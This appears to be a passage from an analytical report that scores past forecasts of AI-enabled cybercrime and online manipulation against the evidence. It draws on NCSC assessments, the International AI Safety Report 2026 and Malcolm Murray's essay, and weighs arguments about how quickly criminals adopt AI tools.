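Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes forecasts that look easier to score, because terms such as "likely" and "almost certainly" stand for fixed ranges of probability. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, looked two years ahead. It forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks. In phishing and other deception, it expected the largest gains to go to novices, with "significant uplift" from a low base.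 (The agency uses "uplift" for a gain in ability, whether or not more harm follows.)

The agency did well on one specific prediction, that AI would help attackers pick out valuable items in stolen data. Within weeks of the deadline, EvilTokens was selling an assistant that did this.

The forum studies and the tests by Mai and colleagues make the prediction about novices look doubtful. But novices who only used a chatbot to write better phishing emails might never have mentioned it on the forums.

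The prediction about volume is hard to judge. Reported losses from online crime have grown quickly, but APWG's count of phishing attacks has barely risen. NCSC proposed that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. However, the Aisuru botnet's record attacks would count towards volume and impact, and investigators could explain them without AI. In its annual review for 2024, NCSC (2024) stated that criminals were already using AI "to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks". This is weak confirmation, because the agency was judging its own forecast within a year of making it.

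NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, did not cover influence operations. NCSC expected AI to improve existing techniques rather than create new ones. Its prediction that criminal use of AI was highly likely to increase as AI spread through society was almost certain to come true. A more useful prediction was that skilled criminals would find ways round the safeguards on existing models and sell AI tools as a service, which would help novices. EvilTokens and the autonomous hacking tool that Bitsight found in 2026 support the prediction that criminals would sell AI tools. It is still unclear whether novices have gained much.

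### A forecast that can still fail

The agency's warnings became more urgent in 2026. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that its head, Richard Horne, warned in November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" within months. The main reason is AI that finds software flaws, which is not manipulation. But Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* reports that the agency also expects AI to help with social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and warned of AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028.

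In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, had similarly warned that AI would transform hacking in months, not years. Five months later, Martin reported, experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in attackers exploiting them.

Horne's forecast can be scored against the agency's next annual review, which should appear in late 2027. Provided the review counts incidents in the same way as before, the forecast succeeds if the increase is larger than in any earlier year. Horne forecast only a "real prospect", so a flat count would not disprove it, but it would still be evidence against a fast rise.

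How attackers got in is better evidence about manipulation than the total number of incidents. If incidents rise sharply but a smaller share begin with a deceived employee, AI is probably helping people who break into software more than people who trick victims.

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* forecasts that low-skilled criminals will use AI phishing services between 2026 and 2028. EvilTokens already comes close to this. A stricter test would be whether, by the end of 2028, such services account for half of the phishing that a large email provider blocks. Tycoon 2FA reached that share at Microsoft in mid-2025.

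The next table scores the forecasts separately for first use, common use and harm.

| Forecast | Deadline | First use | Common use | Rise in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | February 2023 | Right about cloned voices | No sign that tailored phishing took over | Too vague |
| Solaiman and colleagues, 2019 | None | Right, but undated | Too vague | Too vague |
| Aksela and colleagues, 2022 | December 2024 for deception, December 2027 for spread to the less skilled | Right | Open | Too vague |
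| Goldstein and colleagues, 2023 | None | Right | Unknown | No sign of greater persuasion |
| Simon and colleagues, 2023 | None | No forecast | No forecast | Fits so far, but too vague |
| NCSC, January 2024 | January 2026 | Right | No forecast | Losses rose, cause unknown |
| NCSC, May 2025 | 2027 | Right | Open | Open |
| Horne, November 2026 | "Coming months" | No forecast | No forecast | Open |

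The table has fewer independent forecasts than rows. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, for example, worked on both the 2018 report and the GPT-2 paper. The first-use column also overstates the forecasters' accuracy, because a single documented case counts as a correct forecast.

### The international assessment of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research for policymakers published in February, says that criminals use AI-generated content for scams, but nobody can say how large the problem is because many victims never report scams and the statistics are unreliable. It describes real-world use of AI for manipulation more broadly as documented but "not yet widespread", and found little systematic evidence that AI-generated content works better than what people write.

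This judgement is based partly on the finding that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. This is probably an underestimate because AI text is hard to identify, but the share in spam is far higher. Spammers need many versions of a message, while a single misleading post typed in a minute can spread widely.

The review draws firmer conclusions from laboratory results. It reports that AI persuades people at least as well as non-experts do, and that evidence of its ability to produce manipulative content grew in 2025. One study it cites found that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.6 points. The covert and open chatbots that Velez and colleagues compared differed by 20 points, so getting people into a real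 conversation seems to matter far more than using a larger model.

The review also cites a study in which AI-written consumer complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation. A company has to read its complaints, just as Idaho had to receive its comments. AI-written text may therefore most help people who already have a reader, including fraudsters who write to an accounts department.

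The review lists reasons why manipulation might be harder outside the laboratory. Distributing content often costs more than producing it, people have more to lose by changing their minds, and they hear competing views. The review says the risks could rise sharply or level off. It came out before much of the 2026 evidence, including the EvilTokens case.

### Why AI-enabled crime is hard to find

In an essay published in 3 Quarks Daily on 5 May 2025, Malcolm Murray asked where all the AI-enabled cybercrime was. The year before, he had run a study in which cybersecurity experts forecast large increases in cybercrime by then. He found that attacks and losses were rising, but saw no jump that AI might explain. He considered six possible reasons for the lack of a jump and rated how plausible each was.

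| Possible reason | Plausibility, in his view | Evidence from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' safeguards keep criminals out | Low | Ways round safeguards often stopped working within a week, but ordinary text needs none |
| Criminals adopt AI slowly | Low | Fast for spam, slow for cloned voices |
| Criminals are waiting for the right moment | Very low | Sellers advertise AI tools openly |
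| AI does worse in practice than in tests, and people have to fix its mistakes | Medium to high | Forum users distrusted AI-written code in early 2025 |
| Crime already pays well without AI | High | Most phishers ignored relays while simpler kits still worked |
| AI helps with only some steps of an attack | High | Criminals still need accounts that can receive stolen money |

The case evidence mostly supports his ratings, though he probably underrated safeguards. His argument that adoption would not be slow is also weak. He notes that personal computers took 14 years to reach 50 million users, while ChatGPT took five days to reach a million. These milestones aren't comparable, and signing up for a chatbot is very different from using it in a profitable fraud.

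His fourth reason is weaker now than when he wrote, because AI coding tools improved and forum users took them up in large numbers from January 2026. The last two reasons have held up better. Suppose a gang steals 40 bank logins a week but has enough accounts to receive money from only 20 of them. If AI doubles the stolen logins to 80, the gang can still use only 20. Murray compares this to electricity, which factories took decades to make full use of because they had to redesign how they worked.

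The experts in his study may have been right that crime would rise but wrong that AI would cause it. Losses reported to the FBI doubled between 2022 and 2025, but few of the complaints mentioned AI.

### Whether earlier tools are a fair comparison

People disagree about how much we can learn about the misuse of language models from Storm, Mirai and relay phishing. Those who expect the models to help attackers quickly have good reasons to doubt the comparison. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ChatGPT grew from 200 million to 700 million weekly users in a year. A relay toolkit needs a server, a web domain and some technical knowledge, while a chatbot needs only a browser. When an AI company improves its model, every user gets the improvement at once, including criminals.

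The best reply is that lack of access was often not what held attackers back. Relay toolkits were free for years before many phishers wanted them. Easy access can make both the first use and the widespread use of a tool come sooner, but harm may not rise as a result, and nobody has measured such a rise from machine-written spam.

A stronger argument for fast uplift is that an AI agent could hold all of a fraudster's conversations with victims. Earlier tools sent more messages or infected more machines, but people still had to answer the victims, and Herley's model of the Nigerian scams shows how much that work limits a fraudster. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues foresaw a version of this change, with criminals automating payment processing and negotiations with ransomware victims. If agents can do such work reliably, the history of tools that only sent messages may be a poor guide to AI misuse.

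Those who expect criminals to adopt AI agents slowly can argue that criminals already have cheap labour. At the global average wage of $2.25 an hour that Heiding and colleagues used, a ten-minute conversation costs under 40 cents, so replacing it with an agent saves little per victim. The saving is larger for fraudsters who talk to hundreds of people who never pay. Agents also need accounts, and platforms have begun to check for real phones.

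The main historical argument that attackers will be slow to adopt AI is that they changed tools when defences or profits gave them a reason to, as with misspelled spam and relay phishing. Plain methods still work on many people, so most criminals may not need sophisticated uses of AI.

This argument can also support a forecast of sudden change. Passkeys, better filters and stricter payment checks are blocking some of the simple methods, and criminal vendors are ready to sell replacements. Relay phishing spread quickly once phishers had a reason to use it, and EvilTokens spread faster still. Several quiet years after ChatGPT would therefore be weak evidence that the next few will be quiet.

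The argument about money is harder to rebut, because a fraudster who writes perfect emails still needs a bank account to receive the payment. Writing faster doesn't stop a bank from freezing that account.

But writing can help criminals get accounts, because some belong to victims of other scams who are persuaded to pass money on, as in the Missouri house purchase. Recruiting them takes long, friendly conversations, which language models are good at. If AI lets fraudsters run more romance scams, it may also give them more people to move stolen money. The supply would still be limited, but this is the most plausible way for better writing to ease the shortage of accounts. Banks could test it by recording how many of the people who pass on stolen money were themselves deceived, and whether the first contact came from a chatbot.

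The choice of cases also affects the comparison. Storm, Mirai and Tycoon 2FA are famous because they worked. Attackers have surely tried and dropped many other tools that left few records. A history made up mostly of successes exaggerates how often new tools catch on. It could also miss tools that work without being noticed.

Generated faces avoid some of these problems because they are a product of generative AI and anyone could get one from a free website without installing anything. Influence operations adopted them much faster than phishers adopted relays, but the faces did not help the operations evade Meta's investigators.
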